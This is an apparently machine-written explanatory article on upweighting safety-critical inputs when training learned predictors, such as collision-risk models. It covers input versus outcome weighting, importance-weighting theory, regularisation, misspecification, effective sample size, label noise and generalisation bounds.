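# Effects of upweighting safety-critical inputs when training a learned predictor

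## What it means to upweight safety-critical inputs

A learned predictor is a model fitted to data that outputs a probability, a number or a forecast for each input. Hospitals use such models to estimate the chance of disease from a scan, and carmakers use them to anticipate what other road users will do. Some errors matter far more than others, so developers often upweight dangerous cases, which means making errors on those cases count for more during training. The upweighted cases are called safety-critical inputs, and a wrong prediction on one of them could contribute to serious harm. All other inputs are called ordinary inputs. The designer decides which inputs are safety-critical and may misclassify some.

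For example, suppose a predictor estimates the probability that a car will collide within the next five seconds, based on the last second of camera and sensor data, the car's speed and its planned path. The training set contains a million moments recorded on roads and in simulators, each labeled with whether a collision followed. The designer marks every moment with a pedestrian near the car's path as safety-critical, and these make up 1% of the set.

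Fitting the model requires a loss function, which assigns each pair of prediction and outcome a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. A common choice for probabilities is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. If a collision follows, the loss is 0.11 for a predicted collision probability of 90% and 2.3 for one of 10%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) distinguishes this average, the empirical error, from the expected error, which is the average over the whole distribution that generates the inputs. Nobody can observe the expected error directly, so training minimises the empirical error instead.

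### Why an average neglects rare dangerous cases

Suppose that 1% of inputs are safety-critical, and that a change to the parameters lowers the loss by 0.001 on every ordinary input and raises it by 0.09 on every safety-critical one. The ordinary inputs lower the average loss by 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, and the safety-critical inputs raise it by 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009. The average falls, so the change counts as an improvement, although the predictor has become much worse around pedestrians. At this frequency, an improvement on ordinary inputs outweighs any deterioration on safety-critical inputs that is less than 99 times as large.

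*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes the same tradeoff, in which statistical learning achieves a low overall error rate by sacrificing performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. The committee objects that harms are more severe in some scenarios than in others, so error rates in those scenarios should be much lower. It names cost-sensitive learning, a family of methods that build unequal error costs into training, as one way to achieve this. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, contrasts average-case accuracy, the usual concern in machine learning, with worst-case accuracy in settings where a system might hit a pedestrian or a worker.

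Upweighting should not be expected to close the whole gap between a learned predictor's accuracy and what safety-critical systems require. The National Academies committee compared the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common baseline for such systems, one error in a billion, and concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone could not bridge the difference. In a conference talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), Dietterich proposes deliberately collecting training data until they cover every scenario, with sampling driven by risk. Upweighting needs only a multiplier and no new recordings, which explains much of its appeal. This is also one of its limits, because counting one pedestrian example fifty times adds no information about other pedestrians.

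Rarity also makes training noisier. Each training step uses a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters the loss fastest. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) considers the case in which ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. An estimate from all the data then has at least 1/p times the variance of an estimate from the safety-critical examples alone, where p is their frequency. This assumes that the size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is safety-critical. If 1% of examples are safety-critical, the variance is at least 100 times as large. This is a good reason to give dangerous cases more influence, but not to discard the rest, because a predictor of collision risk also has to be right on an empty road, where ordinary examples do carry information.

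### Forms of upweighting

The plainest method multiplies the loss. Example i receives a weight w_i, and training minimises

(1/n) Σ w_i × loss_i

instead of the plain average. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, applied this to a model that predicts a car's path from camera images. Hard braking covers about 1.5% of the frames in their driving logs, so it adds little to an averaged loss. They gave frames with braking or launching weights of up to 15 and left the others at 1. Larger weights also inflate the total loss, which acts like an unintended increase in the size of each training step, so they rescaled the weights to average 1. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Before rescaling, no frame counts for less than it did in the original loss; after rescaling, every ordinary frame does.

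A developer can instead leave the loss alone and draw the dangerous examples more often. Drawing an example 50 times as often has the same average effect on the gradient as multiplying its loss by 50, up to a constant, though the noise from batch to batch differs. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compares several such schemes with uniform sampling for driving policies (models that choose the car's actions) learned from logged data, and reports far fewer collisions and off-road events with the weighted schemes. It also reports that weighting single timesteps helped quick reactions more, while weighting whole scenarios helped long-range planning more. Weights can also apply to parts of an example. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) trains a world model (a predictor of how an environment will develop given its state and an action) that generates video. Background dominates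 an equally weighted loss over the image, so the training method multiplies the loss in the regions around other road users.

What the weight depends on matters more than how the developer applies it. Input weighting uses only what the predictor can know when it makes its prediction, such as "a pedestrian is near the car". Outcome weighting uses the true answer, such as "a collision followed". The two are easy to confuse in the running example because both seem to emphasise danger. However, a rule that upweights every moment with a pedestrian nearby includes the many occasions on which nothing happened. A rule that upweights collisions leaves those occasions out, which pushes the predicted probabilities upwards. For a related reason, Liu and Feng warn in the 2022 preprint of their paper against a critical set made up only of crashes, and say it should also contain near misses. Sudhakar and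 colleagues used outcome weighting, since they took their weights from the recorded future, which their model has to predict.

Weights may also change during training. Focal loss, which Sudhakar and colleagues list among earlier schemes, reduces the weight of examples that the model already handles well, and hard-example mining focuses training on the ones it gets wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation trains against the worst of a set of possible distributions. With these methods, the designer does not have to fix every weight in advance. But a large loss is an imperfect sign of danger, because it can also come from a wrong label or an unlikely outcome after a sensible forecast. *SAIL* (2026), a study of trajectory prediction, notes that the field still has no consistent definition of a "long-tail" case, and that marking cases by rarity alone or by loss alone overlooks critical ones.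 The National Academies committee also cautions that a single model built to be robust to every distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly.

### Input weights as an imagined distribution

Input weighting has an exact interpretation. Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs in the training data, w(x) the weight of input x, and W the average weight under P. Define a new distribution

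Q(x) = w(x) P(x) / W.

Writing out the average as a sum or integral and substituting Q gives

average of w(x) × loss under P = W × average of loss under Q.

W is a constant, so it doesn't affect which model minimises the expression. Minimising the weighted loss on the real data is therefore equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on data from Q, an imagined world with more dangerous inputs. Statisticians usually work in the opposite direction, starting from a known target distribution and weighting each example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x). This is called importance weighting, and Kimura and Hino give the proof in that form. The proof requires that the chance of each outcome, given the input, be the same in both distributions. Input weighting meets this condition because the weights depend only on the input. The car meets pedestrians more often in the imagined world, but the danger in any given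 situation is unchanged.

How many more dangerous inputs the imagined world contains follows from simple arithmetic. If safety-critical inputs have frequency p and weight w, and ordinary inputs have weight 1, the first group contributes wp to the total weight and the second 1 − p. The share held by safety-critical inputs is

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With p = 1% and w = 50, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99) = 0.5 / 1.49, or about 34%. In the weighted data, pedestrians are near the car in about one moment out of three instead of one in a hundred. The ordinary inputs fall from 99% of the total to 66%, so each loses a third of its influence. The exchange rate falls from 99:1 to about 2:1. The change of parameters described earlier would still gain 0.00099 on ordinary inputs, but it would now lose 50 × 0.0009 = 0.045 on the safety-critical ones, so it would no longer count as an improvement in training.

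| Frequency of safety-critical inputs | Share at w = 10 | Share at w = 50 | Share at w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 34% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

The effect of a weight depends on how often the weighted events occur. A factor of 1,000 gives events that occur once in a hundred moments about 91% of the total weight, but it gives events that occur once in a million only about 0.1%. Liu and Feng report that the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks for self-driving cars is often above a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. The weights in RedLight-VLA are mild by this measure, since hard-braking frames would hold at most about 19% of the total even if all of them had the maximum weight of 15.

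### Blind spots and the unweighted twin

A blind spot is a set of inputs on which the predictor is wrong but neither its stated confidence nor its test results show the error. Suppose the collision predictor gives a risk of 0.1% whenever a cyclist swings out from behind a parked lorry at dusk, but the true risk is 2%. The low number looks like confidence, and if the test set contains a dozen such moments among a hundred thousand, the average test loss will look fine as well. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that standard driving benchmarks often under-sample the main sources of risk. Because no pedestrian is near the car, the designer's rule treats the cyclist case as an ordinary input, and upweighting other inputs has reduced its influence.

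The predictor might have failed here even with equal weights. The training data may so rarely combine dusk, a cyclist and a lorry that no weighting scheme would have produced a good estimate. In his talk, Dietterich said that learning theory offers guarantees only for inputs drawn from the training distribution, and that the error can be arbitrarily large where the data cover a region poorly. Alternatively, the predictor might have handled cyclists tolerably under equal weights and lost that ability when training put more weight on pedestrians. Testing the weighted model alone can't show which explanation is true, because the model would look the same in both cases.

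A second model, trained with the same architecture, data and procedure but with every input's weight set to 1, can show whether the weights caused the blind spot. If this model also gives 0.1%, the blind spot was there without the weights. If it gives something near 2%, the weights are the likely cause. Two runs of the same procedure can differ by chance, so a careful comparison needs several models of each kind. It also needs unweighted scores on small slices of the ordinary inputs, because a weighted test score would discount the errors at issue.

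The RedLight-VLA experiment isolates the effect of the weights on path prediction but not on false stops. The model with weights alone predicted paths slightly better than an otherwise identical model without them. Its average error over three seconds was 0.264 metres near traffic lights, compared with 0.274, and 0.259 metres elsewhere, compared with 0.268. The full system, which combined the weights with extra training on traffic lights and stop lines, made more false stops at green lights than the baseline (3.9% against 3.2%). Sudhakar and colleagues did not measure false stops for the weights-only model, but the model with the extra training and no weights had an even higher rate, 4.0%. This suggests that the weights' emphasis on braking did not cause the increase, although these are point estimates without error bars.

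The question is when upweighting changes what a predictor learns, when it has no lasting effect, and when it makes predictions worse on the inputs left with less weight. Part of the answer is mathematical and depends on whether the model can represent the true relation, how many examples there are, and whether the model is large enough to fit them all. Controlled experiments can test the mathematics by training an unweighted twin alongside the weighted model. Evidence from weather forecasting, driving and language models is closer to practice, but, as with the false stops at green lights, it may lack the twin needed to isolate the effect of the weighting. Coverage of dangerous cases also matters to at least one formal safety argument, the Scientist AI proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which relies on a predictor's accuracy on the queries of interest.

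## How weights change the best fit a model can reach

Suppose the developer of the collision predictor had unlimited data and an optimiser that always found the best available parameters. Any difference between the weighted model and the same model trained without weights would then come from the weights alone. Under input weighting, a model that can represent the true relation between inputs and outcomes reaches the same fit with any positive weights. A misspecified model can't represent that relation with any parameters, so it must make some errors, and the weights determine where they fall. Outcome weighting changes the fit in both cases.

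### Why a flexible model reaches the same fit

Let r(a, x) be the average loss from predicting a at input x, taken over the outcomes that can follow x. The weighted risk is the weighted loss averaged over the whole distribution of inputs:

R_w(f) = ∫ w(x) r(f(x), x) P(x) dx.

A fully flexible model can change its prediction at one input without changing it at any other, so it minimises the integral by minimising r(f(x), x) separately at every x. At a given input, w(x) P(x) is a positive number multiplying the loss, so it does not change which prediction gives the lowest loss. That prediction is the true probability under log loss and the average outcome under squared error.

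If the true collision risk is 2% when a cyclist swings out from behind a parked lorry at dusk, predicting 2% gives an average log loss of 0.098, and predicting 0.1% gives 0.139. A weight of 50 raises these losses to 4.90 and 6.96, and a weight of 0.1 lowers them to 0.0098 and 0.0139. The 2% prediction has the lower loss in all three cases.

This holds for any model that can represent the true distribution, even if the model isn't fully flexible. Tian (2024) gives a short proof for log loss in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides. At any input, a candidate model's average loss exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is never negative. The true parameters therefore do at least as well as any others at every input, so they are optimal under every distribution of inputs. For example, a logistic regression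 with two parameters meets the condition if the true risk follows a logistic curve.

If an input's weight is exactly zero, the integrand is zero whatever the model predicts, so training does not constrain the prediction at that input. The output there depends on the architecture, the starting parameters and whatever the model learned elsewhere. The same is true of inputs that never occur in the training distribution, because P(x) is zero and no weight can make the integrand nonzero. A developer who trains only on moments with pedestrians has no grounds for trusting the predictor on an empty road, even with unlimited data.

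### What a regularisation penalty changes

Developers usually add a regularisation penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the size of the parameters or the roughness of the fitted function, which discourages extreme fits. The weights multiply the loss but not the penalty, so raising an input's weight makes its loss larger relative to the penalty and moves the optimum.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly how weights change the fit in kernel ridge regression, a method that builds its prediction from similarity functions centred on the training inputs and penalises complicated functions. With n examples and a penalty of strength λ, the weighted fit is identical to one in which example i has its own penalty strength, nλ / w(x_i). Examples with small weights get a stronger penalty, so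 the model fits them less closely.

Suppose 90% of inputs are ordinary and 10% are safety-critical, the true value is 1 for both, and the model has a separate free value for each kind. It is trained on squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 times the square of each value, so a kind of input with total weight m gets the fitted value m / (m + 0.1). With equal weights, the model predicts 0.9 on ordinary inputs but only 0.5 on safety-critical ones, because the rarer inputs contribute less to the loss and the penalty therefore affects their value more. Giving safety-critical inputs a weight of 9 raises their value to 0.9 and leaves the ordinary value at 0.9. If the developer then rescales the weights to average 1, as Sudhakar and colleagues did for their driving model, both values fall to 0.83. Predictions on ordinary inputs are then worse than with equal weights, even though the model has a separate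 parameter for them.

Gogolashvili and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by shrinking the penalty to zero as the amount of data grows. If a developer keeps the penalty fixed, the weights will still have an effect, however much data there is.

### When one value has to serve two kinds of input

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the classic result on misspecified models. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each outcome, given the input, unchanged. Shimodaira asked how to weight the training examples when the population of interest has a different input distribution from the sample. For a misspecified model, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio, written Q(x)/P(x) in the notation used earlier for the imagined world. Equal weights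 are best when the model is correctly specified. With moderate amounts of data, the best choice lies between these extremes, and Kimura and Hino describe Shimodaira's compromise, which raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1.

The simplest misspecified model is a single constant. Let 90% of inputs be ordinary with true value 0, let 10% be safety-critical with true value 1, and require one prediction a for all of them. With weight w on the safety-critical inputs, training minimises

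0.9 a² + 0.1 w (1 − a)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = w / (9 + w).

| Weight w | Fitted value | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, safety-critical | Plain average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

No weight removes the error, because no constant equals both 0 and 1. Changing the weight only shifts error from one kind of input to the other. Raising w from 1 to 3 cuts the safety-critical error by almost a third and raises the unweighted average error by only 0.02, because the unweighted fit minimizes that average and the error curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Raising w from 9 to 81 cuts the safety-critical error by a similar absolute amount but raises the average by 0.48.

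If the model instead has one free value for ordinary inputs and another for safety-critical ones, it fits 0 and 1 exactly at any positive weight, including w = 1 and w = 9. Only the model has changed from the previous case, so predicting the effect of a weight of 9 requires knowing what the model can represent.

The weighted constant at w = 9 has a higher average error, but it can still be the better choice if some errors are more harmful than others. If an error on a safety-critical input is nine times as harmful as other errors, total harm falls from 0.738 with the unweighted constant to 0.45 with the weighted one. Similarly, the density-ratio result justifies a weight of 50 for a misspecified collision predictor if errors near pedestrians are 50 times as harmful as other errors, or if the car will operate where there are 50 times as many pedestrians. It does not justify choosing a multiplier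 just because it seems large enough.

Inputs that the designer didn't mark can gain or lose. In the constant model, an unmarked dangerous input with a true value of 1 would benefit from the weights along with the marked ones, and its squared error would fall from 0.81 to 0.25 at w = 9. But sharing parameters can also do damage that is hard to see. Suppose a model has separate baselines for pedestrian moments and all other moments, but only one number for how much dusk changes the risk score. Near pedestrians, dusk lowers the true score by 1, perhaps because drivers slow down. Everywhere else it raises the score by 1. If dusk is equally common in both groups and pedestrian moments make up 10% of the data, the least-squares estimate of the dusk effect is

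(0.9 − 0.1w) / (0.9 + 0.1w).

With equal weights, the fitted effect of dusk on the risk score is 0.8, close to the true effect on most of the road. At w = 9 it is 0, so dusk doesn't change the model's score. At w = 81 it is −0.8, so the model lowers the score at dusk for the cyclist behind the lorry, when the true score rises. The weights cause this error, and the same model trained with equal weights wouldn't make it.

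### Outcome weights change the answer itself

None of the reassurance about flexible models carries over to outcome weighting. Let η be the true probability of a collision at some input, let q be the prediction, and multiply the loss by c whenever a collision follows. The average log loss at that input is

−[c η ln q + (1 − η) ln(1 − q)].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives cη / q = (1 − η) / (1 − q), which rearranges to

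q / (1 − q) = c × η / (1 − η).

The best prediction has odds c times the true odds. A true probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so with c = 99 the odds become even and the model predicts 50%. With the same c, a true 0.1% becomes 9%, and a true 10% becomes 92%. Squared error gives the same formula. More data and a more flexible model only bring the predictions closer to these inflated values.

Because c is known, the change is reversible. Solving for the true probability gives

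η = q / (q + c (1 − q)).

At q = 50% and c = 99, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 49.5), or 1%. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) derives an equivalent inverse for any smooth loss that is strictly proper, meaning its average is lowest only at the true probability. The method is analytical, so it needs no extra data to recalibrate the model, but it does need scores that match the optimum of the weighted loss.

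Weighting multiplies every input's odds by the same factor, so the inputs keep the same order from least to most risky. The best decisions also stay the same, provided that the threshold moves too. If a missed collision is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should raise an alarm whenever 99η exceeds 1 − η, that is, when the true risk η is above 1%. A threshold of 1% on the unweighted model therefore gives the same alarms as a threshold of 50% on a model trained with c = 99, but only the unweighted model also gives a usable probability.

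Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule for how far to change the proportion of negative examples so that a standard classifier makes the right decisions under unequal costs. He nevertheless recommended training on the data as given and then computing decisions from the estimated probabilities, which researchers usually call thresholding, or threshold moving. He recommended this partly because rebalancing the classes had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree learners of the time. Thresholding also makes it easier to adapt when costs change. An operator who later decides that a missed collision is 500 times as bad as a false alarm can lower the threshold on an unweighted model without retraining it.

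It is easy to weight by outcome accidentally. Suppose annotators use later video frames to mark moments as safety-critical when a pedestrian is near the car, including pedestrians who were hidden from the camera behind a parked van at the time. Say a pedestrian is hidden behind one van in ten, and the collision risk is 5% with a hidden pedestrian and 0.1% without. The correct prediction on seeing a van is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.59%. With a weight of 50 on the marked moments, the optimum becomes (50 × 0.005 + 0.0009) / (50 × 0.1 + 0.9), about 4.3%. This happens because the mark carries information about the outcome that the predictor doesn't have, even though the rule looks like input weighting. The simple inverse formula can't correct the inflation, since it differs from one input to the next and is absent where nothing can hide.

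### What the theorems say about a changed input distribution

The pointwise argument is only about optimal fits, so it does not settle whether weighting could help a correctly specified model get closer to the optimum. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answer this question for parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters. They study covariate shift, where a model is trained on one input distribution and its error is measured on another. Their unweighted method is maximum likelihood, which minimises the plain average log loss.

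They prove that, with n training examples, the extra loss on the new distribution is at most of the order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

ignoring a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions, which measure how precisely data from each would pin down the parameters, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They also prove a lower bound that applies to any method whatsoever and agrees with this one up to a constant factor. Unweighted training is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no alternative has a substantially better worst case.

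In their linear-regression example, the training inputs are d independent standard normal variables, and the target inputs have a mean shifted by a distance s and a variance of σ² in each direction. The trace in the formula is then s² + σ²d. With ten variables and unit variance, a shift of 5 raises the trace from 10 to 35, so predicting in the new region is three and a half times as hard. Reweighting the training data can't lower that number. The bound that Ge and colleagues derive for weighted training is never smaller than the unweighted one when the model is correct, and it holds only if the density ratio has an upper limit.

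Weighting can be necessary when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues show that in some misspecified cases, unweighted maximum likelihood settles on the wrong parameters however much data it gets, while the weighted version finds the best available fit for the target. However, their proof that weighting is minimax optimal covers only specially constructed examples, so it doesn't guarantee that weighting is the best remedy in general.

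Gogolashvili and colleagues extend the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on the kernel. Their result depends on the projection, the function in the model class that is closest to the truth on average over the inputs. The weights set how much each input counts in that average. When the class doesn't contain the truth, different weights give different projections, and training converges to the one its weights define. When the class does contain the truth, every projection is the truth, and training converges to it under any weights that aren't too extreme. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) likewise summarises the literature as showing that unweighted kernel regression remains minimax optimal with a correct model, bounded density ratios and a suitable penalty, but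 that weighting is necessary when the model is misspecified.

In the 2023 paper's small simulations, the training inputs cluster around 0, the test inputs cluster around 1.5, and the true function is a smooth curve that is flat near 0 and rises on either side. Among polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 7, weighting clearly helped at degree 1, where the model is a straight line. The unweighted line fitted the training region but missed the test region. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows very flexible smooth curves, the best unweighted fit was slightly better than the best weighted one. When Gogolashvili and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with one close to a sudden step, weighting helped again.

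They attribute the benefit in that last case to greater misspecification, since functions with jumps lie outside the Gaussian kernel's class. But with enough data and a weak enough penalty, such a kernel can approximate a step arbitrarily closely, and by their own theory the effect of the weights should then fade. The benefit appeared because the data were finite and the penalty was not zero, which can make a model that is flexible enough in principle behave like a misspecified one.

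### From the theorems to a real network

Ge and colleagues suggest that modern networks are so expressive that they are "approximately" well specified, in which case input weights would have little effect, good or bad. This is plausible for the average input, but a safety argument depends on the rare ones. If the cyclist case makes up ten moments in a million, predicting 0.1% instead of 2% adds about 0.0000004 to the average log loss. A network with that shortfall would count as very nearly well specified by any overall measure, but it would underestimate the danger to the cyclist by a factor of twenty.

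The proofs also rely on assumptions that don't hold for neural networks. Ge and colleagues assume that the training loss has a single lowest point and that the Fisher information is positive definite, which roughly means that every change in the parameters changes the predictions. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network changes the parameters without changing any predictions. They do cover phase retrieval, which has two equally good solutions because a parameter vector and its negative give identical predictions, but leave the general case to future work. Gogolashvili and colleagues likewise leave open what happens when a model has more parameters than examples and still can't represent the truth. Networks that fit every training example pose another problem, because many different functions then minimize the training loss.

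Training also stops before it reaches any optimum. Suppose the earlier model, with separate values for ordinary and safety-critical inputs, starts with both values at 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.1. Each step removes 2% of the remaining safety-critical error at w = 1 and 18% at w = 9. After 50 steps, 36% of that error is left in the unweighted model and about 0.005% in the weighted one, although both are approaching the same fit. A weighted network that does better on safety-critical inputs than an otherwise identical unweighted network may therefore just be closer to the same optimum, and training the unweighted network for longer would test this.

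Correcting for outcome weights can be dangerous when the trained model has not responded to them as theory predicts. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) points out that the odds formula describes the ideal minimiser and that trained models can depart from it. It cites a study of tree ensembles in which class weights barely changed the calibration of the probabilities, even with one class up to 70 times as common as the other. Suppose a collision model trained with c = 99 has also hardly responded to its weights and still predicts a correct 1%. A developer who applies the inverse formula will turn that 1% into 0.01%, underestimating the risk a hundredfold. The developer could catch this mistake before applying the correction by comparing the raw predictions with the observed collision rate on unweighted, held-out data.

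## What weighting costs when data are limited

Weighting inputs can harm a model when training data are limited. A few heavily weighted examples may then account for much of the average loss that training minimises, so random quirks in those examples have more influence on the fitted model. With unlimited data, weighting does no harm if the model can represent the true relation.

### How many examples a weighted set is worth

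Suppose that n independent examples each supply a number with the same variance σ², such as the loss of some fixed model. Their plain average has variance σ²/n. In a weighted average, example i contributes the fraction w_i / Σw_i, so the variance is

σ² × Σw_i² / (Σw_i)².

Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

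n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i².

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits this measure to Kish, who published it in 1965. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one example has all the weight.

Suppose the collision predictor is trained on 10,000 moments. The 100 with a pedestrian near the car get a weight of 50, and the rest get a weight of 1. The weights sum to 5,000 + 9,900 = 14,900, and their squares sum to 250,000 + 9,900 = 259,900. The effective sample size is 14,900² / 259,900, or about 854, so the standard error of the average loss is 3.4 times what it would be with equal weights.

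If the developer instead recorded 5,000 distinct pedestrian moments and kept the 9,900 ordinary ones, pedestrian moments would make up the same 34% of the total weight. Training would target the same imagined distribution, but the effective sample size would be 14,900, more than 17 times as large. The new recordings would also show pedestrians in situations missing from the first hundred, a benefit the formula doesn't measure.

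Copying each pedestrian moment 50 times also produces 14,900 rows with equal weights, and treating the copies as distinct examples would give an effective sample size of 14,900. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) warn in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula doesn't account for this kind of repetition. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) corrects for it by counting each distinct example once and weighting it by its number of copies, which brings the effective sample size back to 854.

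Elvira and colleagues also object that the formula does not account for what is being averaged. The figure of 854 is based on the assumption that losses vary equally everywhere. If only the pedestrian losses varied, the weighted set would be equivalent to 298 examples from the imagined distribution, because a sample of that size would contain 100 pedestrian moments. If only the ordinary losses varied, it would be equivalent to 14,900.

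How much weighting harms the fitted model depends on which parameters the two kinds of input share. If the model has separate parameters for each kind and no penalty, it fits each kind from its own examples, and the weights do no harm. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the effect in linear regression with shared parameters. If both groups follow the same line, the formula implies that weighting raises the expected error due to limited data from σ²(d + 1)/n to about σ²(d + 1)/n_eff, where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of features. With ten features and a noise variance of 1, this error rises nearly twelvefold, from 0.0011 to 0.0129, near pedestrians as well as on empty roads. But the total squared error, which includes the unavoidable noise, rises only from about 1.001 to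 1.013, so the increase can be hard to see in a test score.

### Wrong labels on heavy examples

Weighting also amplifies label errors. If 5 of the 100 pedestrian moments are mislabeled, those 5 account for 0.05% of the total weight under equal weighting and 1.7% at a weight of 50. A collection of 5,000 distinct moments, each with a weight of 1, would have the same expected share at the same 5% error rate, with about 250 wrong labels. However, independent errors would be spread across many situations, and the standard deviation of their total weight between samples would be about 15 instead of 109. If annotators make the same mistake every time, collecting more moments won't remove the error.

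A fixed input weight multiplies the right and wrong labels at an input equally, so it doesn't change their balance at that input. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) suggests on theoretical grounds that upweighting small groups may be somewhat resilient to random label noise, but calls its performance in practice unclear.

Weights based on the loss are more vulnerable to wrong labels, because mislabelled examples get more weight. Just Train Twice upweights the examples that a first model got wrong. In the experiments of *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), it mainly upweighted mislabelled examples and memorised them. Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with higher losses, can fail similarly. When *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) flipped 20% of the labels in one of three groups, Group DRO trained only on that group.

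*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that with 30% label noise, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the predefined group where the model is least accurate. Wrong labels also harm unweighted training, so the weights may not explain the whole drop.

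Trusted labels can lead a weighting method to downweight mislabelled examples instead of upweighting them. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), weights learned with the help of a separate, carefully labelled set fell close to zero for almost all mislabelled minority examples. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that set.

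### A bound on the error of weighted training

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's true loss can exceed its training loss. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derived such bounds for importance weighting. Let P again be the training distribution and Q the target, with density ratio v(x) = Q(x)/P(x). In the example, v is the weight divided by the average weight, which gives 33.6 near pedestrians and 0.67 elsewhere. The bound depends on

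d₂ = Σ Q(x)² / P(x),

which is the average of v(x)² under P. This is 2 raised to the power of the second-order Rényi divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from P. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and otherwise exceeds 1 by the variance of v. Here it is 11.7, or 10,000 / 854, so n/d₂ is the effective sample size.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, the developer chooses among K candidate models, and M is the largest density ratio. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

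true loss under Q ≤ weighted training loss + 2MA/(3n) + √(2d₂A/n),

where A = ln K + ln(1/δ). With 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, the two added terms total 0.045 under equal weights and 0.174 when pedestrian moments have a weight of 50.

Large weights loosen the bound because each heavily weighted example can change the average a lot. One pedestrian moment can change the weighted loss by 0.0034, compared with 0.0001 for any moment under equal weights. The bound must therefore allow for a few unrepresentative pedestrian moments making a poor candidate look good.

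Density ratios, unlike fixed multipliers, often have no maximum. For that case, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that requires only a finite d₂, although its added term shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, explains why weighting can still work when the ratio is unbounded. For example, two bell curves with slightly different centres have an unbounded density ratio, but the very large values occur only where both curves produce almost no examples.

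Cortes and colleagues simulated the effect of an infinite d₂ by training weighted classifiers on clusters of points that were narrower than the target clusters. For bell curves, d₂ is finite only when the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the target spread. The classifier's error fell quickly with more data when this ratio was 0.75, but remained close to 50% even with 5,000 examples when it was 0.3.

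The looser bound in the collision example doesn't show that the weighted model is worse, because an upper bound has to cover unfavourable cases and the true loss may be far below it. The bound also applies only to the average loss under Q, and the model may have got worse on ordinary inputs even if that average is acceptable. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the candidates include a model that is always wrong, and the weights vary enough, then with some fixed probability at least one candidate's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)), or 0.016 here. Weighting therefore does add noise, but the affected candidate could be the always-wrong model, which training would be unlikely to choose. Measuring actual degradation requires comparing the weighted model with an otherwise identical model trained without weights.

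### Weights that reduce noise

Weighting can also make training more precise if it reduces the influence of noisy examples. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for certain regions of the input space.

Their argument starts from the excess loss h, a candidate model's loss on an example minus the best model's loss on it. A model can learn quickly when the variance of h is at most B times its mean, for some modest constant B. This is a Bernstein condition. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, with a loss of 1 for each mistake, and let η(x) be the true probability of yes. The margin is

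ω(x) = |2η(x) − 1|.

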